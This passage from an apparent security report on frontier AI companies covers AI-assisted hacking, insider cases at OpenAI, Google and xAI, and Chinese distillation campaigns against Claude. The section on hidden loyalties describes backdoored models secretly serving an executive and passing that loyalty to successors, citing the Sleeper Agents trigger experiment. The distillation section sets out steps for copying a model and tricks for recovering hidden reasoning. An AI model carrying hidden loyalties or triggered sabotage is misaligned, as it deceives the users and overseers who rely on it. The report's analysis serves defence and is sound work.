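The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262 per cent more serious flaws than the 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in free usage, so some of the rise may reflect more searching. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of free software, tried Mythos Preview, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, but earlier AI tools had already checked the code.

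Exploit writing matters because attacks that use many unknown flaws are one area where RAND scored states well above criminals. A gang with unrestricted use of a model like Mythos Preview could close much of that gap. With a steady supply of working exploits, it might also get through both layers of security in RAND's benchmark for SL3. The gang still would not match an intelligence service, because the model would help much less with planting a spy on the staff or protecting the gang from arrest.

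Criminals also have to get hold of such a model. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic restricted this level of ability to vetted users, and that no model with freely downloadable weights matched it yet. The best comparable open model, GLM 5.2, was roughly level with Anthropic models released four to seven months earlier. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* put Chinese models about seven months behind American ones and cited a UK government assessment that AI's hacking ability was doubling every four months. After the first restricted model with a new hacking skill appears, a company probably has less than a year before anyone can download one that matches it, although a jump as large as Mythos Preview's might take longer to match. Criminals could get access sooner by stealing a vetted user's account.

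So far, the number of flaws that attackers exploit has grown more slowly than the number of known flaws. Garrity counted 495 flaws that attackers began to exploit in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4 per cent of the flaws published in that period. The number of exploited flaws rose 10 per cent from the previous six months, while the number published rose 45 per cent. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws that people found with AI's help, about the same proportion.

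The low percentage is only partly reassuring. By Garrity's count, it had fallen from 2.7 per cent in late 2023 even though the number of exploited flaws kept rising. Garrity also found that attackers got faster, with the median time between a flaw's publication and its first known exploitation falling from 120 days in 2025 to 80. These figures leave out flaws that nobody has caught an attacker using. They are also a poor guide to attacks like the one on TanStack, which abused permissions that TanStack had granted to its own release system.

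AI has made one scarce and expensive skill much cheaper for anyone who can use the best models, but for most of 2026 the companies that built those models decided who could use them. The claim that criminals can now do what once took a state team is therefore too strong.

### Whether defenders gain more

Defenders can use the same tools, and Garrity concluded that giving defenders advanced models is more likely to help them than attackers. Defenders have the source code, and they can start before attackers do if the developer restricts access to a new model. Palo Alto Networks, a security company with early access to Mythos Preview, said it did a year's worth of testing in under three weeks with the latest models. The curl result also suggests that well-maintained software may eventually have few flaws left to find.

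Finding a flaw does not protect anyone until somebody fixes it and users install the fix. Anthropic claimed more than 23,000 findings from its programme, but by Garrity's mid-year count only 126 had led to published records. More than 150 findings had passed the disclosure deadline in Anthropic's own policy without any update from the company. The Center for AI Safety had expected this problem, arguing that a perfect defender could in principle leave an attacker nothing to exploit, but that real organisations often run outdated or badly configured systems.

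A frontier AI company is better placed than most to benefit from AI in defence, because it can test its own code with its newest model before outsiders have access. This helps less with the free software it depends on, where volunteers may have to check and fix whatever the model finds. The company can pay for some of that work. It can also install fixes and new security settings faster across its own machines. Slow installation was the weak point at OpenAI in May.

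### Threats to staff and buildings

Some outside attackers threaten people instead of computers. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a reported threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group, according to Wired. A security plan therefore needs to cover the safety of employees at work and at home. It also needs to cover data centres, where an attacker could stop the servers by damaging the power or cooling. Lawful protest is not an attack, and treating every critic as a suspect would waste effort and make enemies.

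Attackers can also get the company's secrets by threatening staff, and RAND rated criminals as capable of extortion as ordinary state operations. An engineer whose family is threatened may hand over a password and tell nobody, so the company needs a way for staff to report threats quickly without fearing for their jobs.

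## What can employees and other insiders do?

An insider is anyone with legitimate access who misuses it, gives in to pressure to misuse it, or is careless with it. An engineer who hands over a password under threat is therefore an insider threat, even though someone outside planned the attack. At a frontier AI company, insiders include contractors, suppliers' staff and some customers' staff as well as employees. RAND gave an insider who exploits ordinary job access the same grade as a ten-person criminal syndicate, although the insider may spend nothing.

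### Four kinds of insider

Controls against outsiders mostly check whether the person logging in owns the account and whether that account has permission for the request. An insider usually passes both checks. The table shows how this happens at Quillmere, the fictional company from earlier sections.

| Insider | Example at Quillmere | Why controls against outsiders fail |
|---|---|---|
| Thief | An engineer copies design documents before joining a rival. | The engineer has permission to read the documents and needs them for work. |
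| Planted or coerced agent | A foreign service gets an applicant hired, or threatens the family of someone already on the staff. | The person, password and permissions all match. |
| Careless user | A contractor publishes some code with a working key inside it. | Strangers who use the key look like the contractor. |
| Senior figure who misuses control | An executive secretly has a model trained to favour the executive's own interests. | The executive can approve exceptions, and the security staff report to the executive. |

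The same person can move from one kind of insider to another. For example, an engineer who takes files to help with a new job may later sell them to an intelligence service. Logs rarely show whether Quillmere is dealing with a thief or an agent, because both open the same files. Quillmere still has to find out, because a thief may be about to leave, while an agent may stay for years and have fellow agents on the staff.

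### The recorder at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port behind a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI determined that it had been there for about two days and that its contents were encrypted, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Executives often used the room to discuss unreleased research, product plans and dealings with governments.

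On 5 October a hidden camera filmed a man looking behind the television. Prosecutors say he was Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to use the room. OpenAI also named Alfozan as the person who planted the device, and dismissed him. The FBI arrested him on 9 October.

Prosecutors charged Alfozan with one count of intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They did not charge him with espionage. *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026) reported that he had pleaded not guilty and that his trial would start on 20 January 2027.

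Prosecutors have described further evidence that no jury has yet tested. They say Alfozan used his wife's AI chatbot account to research how to build a recorder that starts when someone speaks, allows live listening and encrypts its memory card, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government* (Moon, 2026) reports that prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox, an online storage service, and photographed confidential files. OpenAI said after the arrest that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. Both accounts could be true, because a confidential file may contain none of those things.

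The allegations about Saudi contacts come mainly from a memo that prosecutors filed to keep Alfozan in jail. According to ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026), prosecutors wrote that he had exchanged frequent WhatsApp messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, most recently on 5 October. This person wanted him to join a new AI initiative in Saudi Arabia and repeatedly asked when he would leave OpenAI. He allegedly replied that he would stay until his stock vested. Investigators also found a note headed "Riyadh tasks", which included finding a flat.

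Alfozan had booked a one-way flight to Saudi Arabia for 12 October, at the start of his parental leave. His wife and baby left the country soon after his arrest. Prosecutors say the Saudi government paid for the wife and baby's original tickets and that a Saudi military official rebooked them after the flight was cancelled. The defence replied that the official is the wife's brother-in-law, that she left because of a visa problem, and that she planned to return to support her husband, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese report on his early November court appearance.

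Judge Alex Tse at first kept Alfozan in jail as a flight risk. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles had offered to cover his entire bail, which Tse compared to a blank cheque. In November the defence asked again for his release. According to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), the defence said in its motion that prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume their investigation was complete.

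On 24 November Tse allowed the engineer's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a ban on leaving Northern California. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said. The next day prosecutors asked the court to send the engineer back to jail, arguing that his ties to Saudi Arabia gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that the court would consider the request on 3 December. His lawyer said the engineer was following all the conditions of his release and would not flee, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026).

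Nobody has shown that the Saudi government, or any other, directed the recording. The messages described so far are about a job, and governments and companies around the world try to recruit engineers from OpenAI. Even if a jury finds that Alfozan planted the recorder, those messages would not show that anyone in Saudi Arabia asked him to.

An earlier case involving Twitter shows what prosecutors need for the stronger claim. The US Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* alleged that the three helped get private information from users' accounts and pass it to representatives of Saudi Arabia. A jury later convicted one of the employees, Ahmad Abouammo, of acting as a foreign government's agent and of money laundering, according to the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*. The jury acquitted him of five counts of wire fraud. Prosecutors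 in that case could point to payments and to a government that received the information. Prosecutors have not made comparable evidence against Alfozan public.

Whoever planted the recorder, whatever their motive, did not have to get past the controls on OpenAI's servers, because executives discuss aloud much of the information those servers protect. A company can defend against this cheaply by locking and regularly searching its most sensitive rooms, logging who enters them, and blocking USB ports that nobody needs. OpenAI apparently found this device within days, but even two days of executive meetings could reveal a great deal.

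### Files that leave with staff

The best-documented theft by an insider in AI took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a software engineer, worked on the systems that let thousands of AI chips run as one supercomputer. From May 2022 Ding spent about a year copying more than 1,000 files about Google's chips and the software that coordinates them. Prosecutors described the method:

1. Ding copied text from Google's internal files into Apple's Notes app on a company laptop.
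2. Ding turned the notes into PDF files, so that they no longer looked like the original documents.
3. Ding uploaded the PDFs from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account.

This simple method helped Ding avoid immediate detection because monitoring tools often look for known files being moved, and these were new files made from existing text. During the same period, Ding took a senior role at one Chinese start-up and founded another without telling Google. A colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google entrance so that Ding appeared to be at work while in China.

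Google noticed an upload in December 2023, when Ding was in China. Ding told a company investigator that the files were only a record of work done at Google, and signed a statement saying they had been deleted. A few weeks later, Google learned that Ding had presented one of the start-ups to investors in Beijing. Only then did it search the older logs and find the other uploads. Google might have found them sooner if its investigator had checked the year's uploads at the first warning.

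In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on all 14 counts he faced, seven of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government, but the government need not have ordered it. The evidence included Ding's application to a state-backed talent programme in Shanghai, in which he promised to help China build computing infrastructure that matched the world's best.

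US law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not secret because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury rejected this, but a company that shares its research widely among staff should still worry about the argument.

Ding's case ended in a criminal conviction, but disputes over departing staff more often go to civil courts, where the company has to prove its own losses. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, alleging that the engineer had copied confidential files to a personal device before resigning. In September xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of a campaign to hire xAI's staff to get xAI's secrets. OpenAI denied this.

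In February 2026 a federal judge dismissed xAI's complaint against OpenAI but let xAI revise it. The judge found that xAI had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged anyone to steal, or that the former employees used stolen secrets in their new jobs. A company that hires a rival's engineer is therefore not automatically responsible for what the engineer took. xAI would need evidence from inside OpenAI, which is hard to get before a court orders OpenAI to produce it.

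An engineer who leaves Quillmere for a competitor may remember which of Quillmere's experiments failed, and the competitor would save money by not repeating them. California, where many of these companies are based, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop people from working for a competitor. Quillmere can limit what engineers learn while they work there. When one resigns, it can examine the engineer's recent downloads and cut off access that day, but neither step affects what the engineer remembers.

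### Mistakes with keys

Insiders can expose a company without meaning to. In July 2025, a US government staffer leaked access to xAI's models by publishing a script on GitHub that still contained a private key. This kind of key works like a password for software. Anyone who copied it could send requests to at least 52 models, including one only a few days old.

Krebs on Security reported that a company that scans GitHub for exposed keys alerted the staffer, who took the script down. This stopped new visitors from finding the key, but the key still worked, so anyone who had already copied it could use it. The correct first step was to cancel the key, which only xAI could do.

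A stranger with the leaked key could query the models but not download their weights, so the likely harm was free use, early access to unreleased models, and a chance to copy the models' abilities from their answers. The staffer did not work for xAI, so a security plan that covers only employees would have missed this person, as would one based on spotting signs of disloyalty.

Companies can design systems to limit the damage from such mistakes. A key that expires after an hour is of little use by the time a stranger finds it, and a key that opens one model exposes much less than one that opens 52. Companies can also scan public code for their own keys and cancel any they find without waiting for a reply. These measures are somewhat inconvenient for engineers, but they don't require anyone to investigate a colleague.

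### Applicants who are not who they claim to be

North Korea places workers inside foreign companies by having them apply for remote jobs under stolen or borrowed identities. After a worker passes a video interview, the employer mails a laptop to a US address, where an accomplice keeps it running so the worker can control it from abroad. US prosecutors said in June 2025 that such workers had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies.

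Most of them apparently want the salary, which helps fund the North Korean state. Their access is still dangerous. The FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' code and threatened to publish it unless they were paid. In 2024 the security-training company KnowBe4 hired one of these workers after four video interviews and a background check, which the worker passed by using a real person's identity. KnowBe4 caught the worker when the new laptop began loading malware almost as soon as it arrived.

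AI makes it easier to get and keep a job under a false identity. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used its model Claude to write applications, pass coding tests and then do the job. Some could not program or write professional English without it. Anthropic also raised the problem of false identities in its 2026 filing to investors. Frontier AI companies are attractive targets because they pay well and hold secrets that a state could use.

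An ordinary background check shows whether a name has a clean record, so an applicant with a false identity can pass by choosing a name that does. Quillmere needs to confirm that the person doing the work is the person on the passport. It can meet each new hire in person, hand over the laptop then, and monitor the laptop for remote-control software. It can also limit new employees' access at first. These measures would not stop a state from training a real graduate with a real passport to apply. RAND thought only the best-resourced states could reliably place that kind of agent.

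### Senior staff and hidden loyalties

The people at the top of a company can change what the model does for everyone who uses it, which a thief cannot do. This happened on a small scale at xAI in May 2025, when its chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI said that somebody, whom it did not name, had made an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions and bypassed the usual review. The change was so clumsy that users noticed within hours.

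A careful insider would train the preference into the weights and make it hard to see. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued that a few people could use such hidden loyalties to seize power. Taking over a country today requires the help of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems do more of their work, the plotters need fewer people. Governments and companies would adopt a model that they thought was neutral but that secretly served the head of the company that built it. If the model also helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, and later staff might never learn of it.

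Experiments support one step of this argument, that a behaviour trained into a model can stay hidden. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke it sometimes taught them to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the behaviour harder to find.

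The main objection is that a useful loyalty is much harder to build than a trigger. Writing bad code whenever the year is 2024 takes only a simple rule, but a model that helps a particular person take power has to judge when to act, hide its aim through months of testing, and avoid acting for the wrong person. Its makers would also need to get it past the colleagues who prepare the training data, review the code, and test the result, any of whom could notice and tell the board or the press.

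A 2025 experiment at Anthropic gives that objection some support. Researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, so close inspection can work, though the objective was fairly simple and the model was not trying very hard to outwit its inspectors. The fourth team failed. It could talk to the model but could not see its weights or training data, and customers usually have no more access than that.

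The objection also depends on enough people reading the training data and code themselves, and fewer do as AI systems take over more of the research. Strict compartmentalisation protects methods from spies, but it also reduces the number of staff who can see a whole training run, which can help an executive hide a method.

No public evidence shows that any frontier model has a hidden loyalty, and theft is the more common danger. Protections against hidden loyalties are still worth having, partly because several also help against spies. Quillmere can require two people from different teams to approve every change to training, and keep a record that no executive can erase. It can also let outside auditors examine the weights and data, and give staff a safe way to report concerns to someone the chief executive can't dismiss. AI agents that can change code need similar limits.

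### What vetting and compartments cost

The obvious response to these threats is to give fewer people access to sensitive information, and to give each of them less of it. OpenAI began doing this well before it found the recorder. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited staff access to its most sensitive projects, a practice the company called "information tenting", added fingerprint checks to some rooms and kept some technology on isolated computers. During work on its o1 model, staff had to check that a colleague was in the same "tent" before discussing the project in a shared office.

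Tents slow research, because two teams may solve the same problem separately, or one may repeat an experiment that already failed in another tent. The loss is hard to measure because conversations that never happened leave no record. A company that keeps only a few projects in tents will lose less than one that puts every project in them.

Monitoring has a drawback that is easier to calculate, which is that it flags honest employees. Suppose Quillmere has 2,000 employees, two of whom are stealing from it, and buys a system that catches both but also flags 1 per cent of honest staff each year. Of the roughly 22 people flagged, 20 have done nothing wrong. A flag is therefore a reason to check some logs quietly, but a poor reason to dismiss anyone. If Quillmere treats every flag as an accusation, honest employees will learn to avoid unusual work and keep their worries to themselves. Aschenbrenner's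 complaint to OpenAI's board about weak security shows why a company should want to hear those worries.

Some people want to go further and exclude staff from rival countries, but nationality is only a rough guide to risk. Supporters of a ban can point to the Ding case and to the pressure that a government can put on relatives at home, and the risk is higher for some employees. A ban on Saudi staff, though, would have missed Abouammo, a US citizen whom a jury convicted of acting for Saudi Arabia. An intelligence service that knows about a ban will also recruit people with the right passport.

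Exclusion would also deprive a frontier AI company of many of its best researchers. MacroPolo, an American think tank, estimated that in 2022 about 38 per cent of top AI researchers at US institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than had taken it in the United States. Many could find work elsewhere. A survey of more than 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, published in 2023 after a government campaign against economic espionage, found that 61 per cent had thought about leaving the country. If they returned to China, they would take with them some of the know-how the policy was meant to protect.

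US law also limits such policies. It generally bans employers from discriminating by national origin, and often by citizenship, unless another law or a government contract requires it. Export-control rules can require a licence before a foreign employee sees certain technology, but they do not allow a company to reject every foreign applicant. RAND's highest security levels may conflict with hiring non-citizens, because government clearances usually go only to citizens.

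Quillmere can avoid much of the conflict by basing its rules on jobs instead of nationalities. Everyone who can copy the weights would face the same identity checks, questions about outside work and money, and second-person approval. That might have revealed Ding's start-ups earlier without treating every Chinese engineer as a suspect. All staff need a safe way to report threats, but it would matter most to those with family living under a hostile government.

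## How can customers copy a model they are only paying to use?

A rival can copy much of what a model does by paying for its answers, without planting an employee or breaking into a server. Each answer shows how the model handles one question. In a technique called distillation, the rival collects enough answers to train its own model to respond similarly.

### How distillation works

Suppose a rival of Quillmere, the fictional company from earlier sections, has a reasonable model but wants it to be better at writing software. The rival could do the following:

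1. It prepares a million programming tasks like those its own customers will bring.
2. It opens accounts with Quillmere and sends the tasks through the API, the connection that lets other companies' software send requests to Quillmere's model.
3. It saves the answers, along with as much as it can get of the reasoning that led to them.
4. It throws out bad answers, for instance by running the code and discarding whatever fails.
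5. It trains its own model to give the remaining answers when it receives the same tasks.

AI companies measure text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. If each answer is 10,000 tokens long and Quillmere charges $10 per million tokens, the rival pays $100,000. The answers take up about 40 gigabytes, which is about 7 per cent of what Quillmere's outbound limit of 10 gigabytes a day allows over two months. Quillmere set the limit to slow a thief copying the weights, but it has to let answers through because they are its product.

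Most distillation is ordinary engineering. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. A distilled model can even outperform the one it learned from. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was once ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* attributes much of this to good distillation inside the company.

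In the original technique, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean described in 2015, the student was trained to match the probabilities that the teacher assigned to every possible answer. Companies generally don't reveal those probabilities in full to customers, so someone copying a model has to train the student on the teacher's text alone, which gives it less to learn from.

### What the copier gains and lacks

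Unlike a thief who has the weights, someone who distils Quillmere's model needs a model of their own to start with, and chips and engineers to train it further. Distillation is therefore much more useful to a rival AI company than to a criminal gang.

The copy is also incomplete, because the student learns mainly from the kinds of question the copier asked. Interconnects notes that researchers have often found that a particular teacher's answers unexpectedly made the student worse, and that working out how to use such answers is a research problem.

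Distillation has some advantages over theft for the copier. Stolen weights give a thief only one model, while a customer can start copying the next model the day it goes on sale. Distillation also produces different weights, so a hidden mark in Quillmere's weights file would not show where the copy's abilities came from.

A thief also has to remove the safety training from stolen weights, whereas a distilled model has no safeguards unless the copier builds them. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) adds that a distilled model can help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the copied exchanges contain little about those subjects, because it picks up general reasoning ability that it can apply to almost anything.

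### Anthropic's accusations

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had replied publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

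Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly used proxy services, which resell access and hide who is using it. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests used for copying with those from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it.

The 24,000 accounts averaged about 690 exchanges each in total, which would not look unusual for a single customer. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. Hundreds of them sent variations of the same prompt, shared payment methods or had synchronized activity. Some details in the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within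 24 hours.

*Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that Anthropic made a similar accusation in June against operators linked to Alibaba. Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September it had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese companies and published counts for five of them. The counts cover different periods, so the last column gives an approximate daily average.

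| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Moonshot | over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total overlaps with the June count, so the two can't be added together. The higher numbers may also partly reflect better detection.

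The other two companies were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's exchanges with Claude from data vendors. MiniMax allegedly used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which sold access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed some of their own users' requests to Claude without telling those users, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. A company that checks only its own customers could therefore miss a copier who buys the answers from someone else.

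Outsiders have not verified these counts, as SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* points out. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports limits on selling them advanced chips, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But industry partners who saw the same activity on their own platforms backed up some of the February attributions, and US security agencies later named five of the same companies.

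### The joint advisory and China's reply

NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published on 8 September, alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. It accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique but objects to its use on an industrial scale to extract restricted capabilities.

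According to the agencies, the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". That doesn't mean the government ordered or paid for it, and a large technology company could do everything described in the accusations without government help.

According to the agencies, the companies reached the models through the developers' own APIs, cloud providers that also offer the models, and services that combine many models behind one connection and hide details about the user. They also used proxies known as "transfer stations" and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams to share. When a provider blocked one route, their software switched to another.

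The agencies recommended three defences. AI companies should look for suspicious accounts and patterns of use, such as a new account that immediately runs at its usage limit. They should subtly alter their models' answers to suspected copiers to make them less useful for training. They should also share information with other developers, cloud providers and resellers, since a campaign spread across ten companies may look small to each one.

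Some dates in the advisory are hard to reconcile. According to the advisory, DeepSeek copied several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But those models include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek released updated versions of R1 and V3, so the agencies may have meant those and given the wrong dates.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the accusations were groundless and had no legal basis, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry called distillation a common and neutral practice that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if the United States used the practice as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In a fuller Chinese text, Xinhua's *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026), the ministry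 also complained that some American AI companies abuse their market position by putting broad regional restrictions in their user agreements. The ministry defended distillation in general but didn't address the alleged fake accounts, which are the strongest part of the American case.

### Is distillation the core of these companies' progress?

The agencies also describe distillation as "the critical core" of the six companies' model development, which they infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Scale is weak evidence for that, because the companies could have copied a lot without improving their models much.

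Interconnects assessed in February whether the amounts were large enough to matter. It considered DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges negligible. For MiniMax and Moonshot, it assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. The developers of Olmo 3, an openly published American model, used 20 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model learns from example answers. The copied material could therefore have made a real difference to the later stages of training, but Interconnects doubted that it was crucial.

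Anthropic's September counts weaken part of that argument. DeepSeek's 12.1 million exchanges in two weeks are about 80 times the number that Interconnects had dismissed. On the same assumption about length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. But many exchanges never become training examples. Anthropic found that over ten days in June, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected.

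The other reason for doubt, which applies at any volume, is that the best models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts tasks, gets a score for each attempt and adjusts its weights to score higher. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so a copier can't replace them with Claude's answers and still needs many chips. But Claude can help with the rest of the process. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and Zhipu had it write tasks, which would save a company a lot of work.

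The gap between American and Chinese models doesn't settle the question either. SCSP measures it with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 tests. The American lead fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and then grew to about 9 by November 2025. The agencies date the campaigns from "at least late 2024". If the campaigns did start then, Chinese companies did most of their catching up before them or in their first months, and then lost some ground while the copying continued. But earlier copying may have gone unnoticed, and the lead might have grown more without the campaigns. SCSP itself warns that the narrowing of the gap doesn't show what caused it.

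Researchers could measure the effect much more directly by training the same starting model twice with the same computing power, once with Claude's answers and once with the best material available without them, and comparing the results on new tasks. Anthropic has run part of such a test. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's work, a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 per cent. The difference shows what full reasoning adds to summaries, but measuring Claude's total contribution would also require the score of the same model trained without any of Claude's output.

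Even that would not show how much a particular Chinese company gained, because outsiders don't know what else went into its training. Its internal records would be the best evidence. Without them, the accused companies' next few releases offer a rough test, because Anthropic says its new defences have sharply reduced copying since the summer. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) quotes an April memo in which the White House official Michael Kratsios argued that companies which build on distillation have "fragile foundations". If he is right, the accused companies should fall behind when they lose access. If they keep pace, the agencies' claim will look exaggerated, unless the companies have switched to copying someone else.

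The evidence so far suggests that distillation helps these companies substantially, especially with programming and multi-step tasks, but it does not show that their progress would stop without it. Even if distillation only speeds up their progress, an AI company has good reason to defend against it, because a rival that saves months of work can undercut its prices sooner.

### Did American companies do the same?

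Fortune (2026) questioned where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. American AI companies trained their models on books, articles and code without their authors' consent, and many of those authors now say the models compete with them. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims that it had downloaded pirated books. The judge had ruled that training on books was lawful under US copyright law, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not.

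The comparison is a fair criticism of the companies' principles. A company that trains on a novelist's work without permission will find it hard to justify treating its chatbot's answers as off limits. Those answers may even have less legal protection than the novel, because US copyright protects only work with a human author. An AI company's case against a copier therefore rests more on its terms of service and on how the copier gained access than on copyright.

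The comparison also fails here. Anthropic alleges that the proxy services used false identities, stolen payment cards and API keys stolen from other customers. That would be wrong whatever the copier did with the answers. The ministry's charge of double standards has a similar weakness. American companies have trained on the outputs of Chinese models, but, as the ministry says, the Chinese developers made those models openly available.

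A company that took other people's work without asking can still lose business when a rival copies its model, so its security team doesn't need to decide who has behaved worse.

### What the defences cost honest customers

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (12 October 2026) reports early evidence that new methods cut the amount of data copiers collected by around 90 to 99 per cent. The reduction applies to reasoning taken through Anthropic's own platform, so it is weaker evidence about copiers who buy other people's exchanges with the model. The effect is still large, and it counts against the view that companies can do almost nothing about copying. But most of the measures also affect customers who are not copying anything.

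Anthropic hides Claude's full reasoning and shows a summary, because the full version is more useful to someone copying the model. A programmer who wants to know why Claude made a mistake also gets only the summary. Google stopped showing Gemini's reasoning, probably also to deter copying, although academic researchers had built early work on it. Hiding the reasoning did not end the copying. One company sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different trick for recovering the reasoning, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Anthropic has since stopped new API accounts from editing earlier parts of a conversation, a common step in such tricks, which has forced some developers to rewrite their software.

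Anthropic also uses classifiers, programs that sort suspicious requests from acceptable ones. They wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of harmless requests, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). If Quillmere handled 10 million honest requests a day, an error rate of 0.1 per cent would block 10,000 of them. An AI agent that sent 500 requests to finish one job would have a 39 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block if errors fell at random. In practice errors probably cluster, so most customers would never notice them, while a few, perhaps those who ask the model to explain its work, would be blocked repeatedly. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for certain blocked requests to make repeated attempts expensive, so honest customers can be charged for requests that were blocked by mistake.

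Usage limits have a similar problem. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. A programmer who runs several AI agents can send that many in a day. A limit low enough to stop the copier would also drive away some of Quillmere's best customers, and the copier could get around it by opening more accounts.

Identity checks make extra accounts harder to get. Anthropic can require users to verify who they are when it sees signs of resale or of access from a country it does not serve, and it bans those who don't. It had already tightened its checks on students, security researchers and start-ups, because copiers most often exploited the programmes meant for these groups. Honest users in these groups may have little paperwork to show and can easily go elsewhere. The checks may reject some of them and still let through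 a proxy service that uses a stolen identity.

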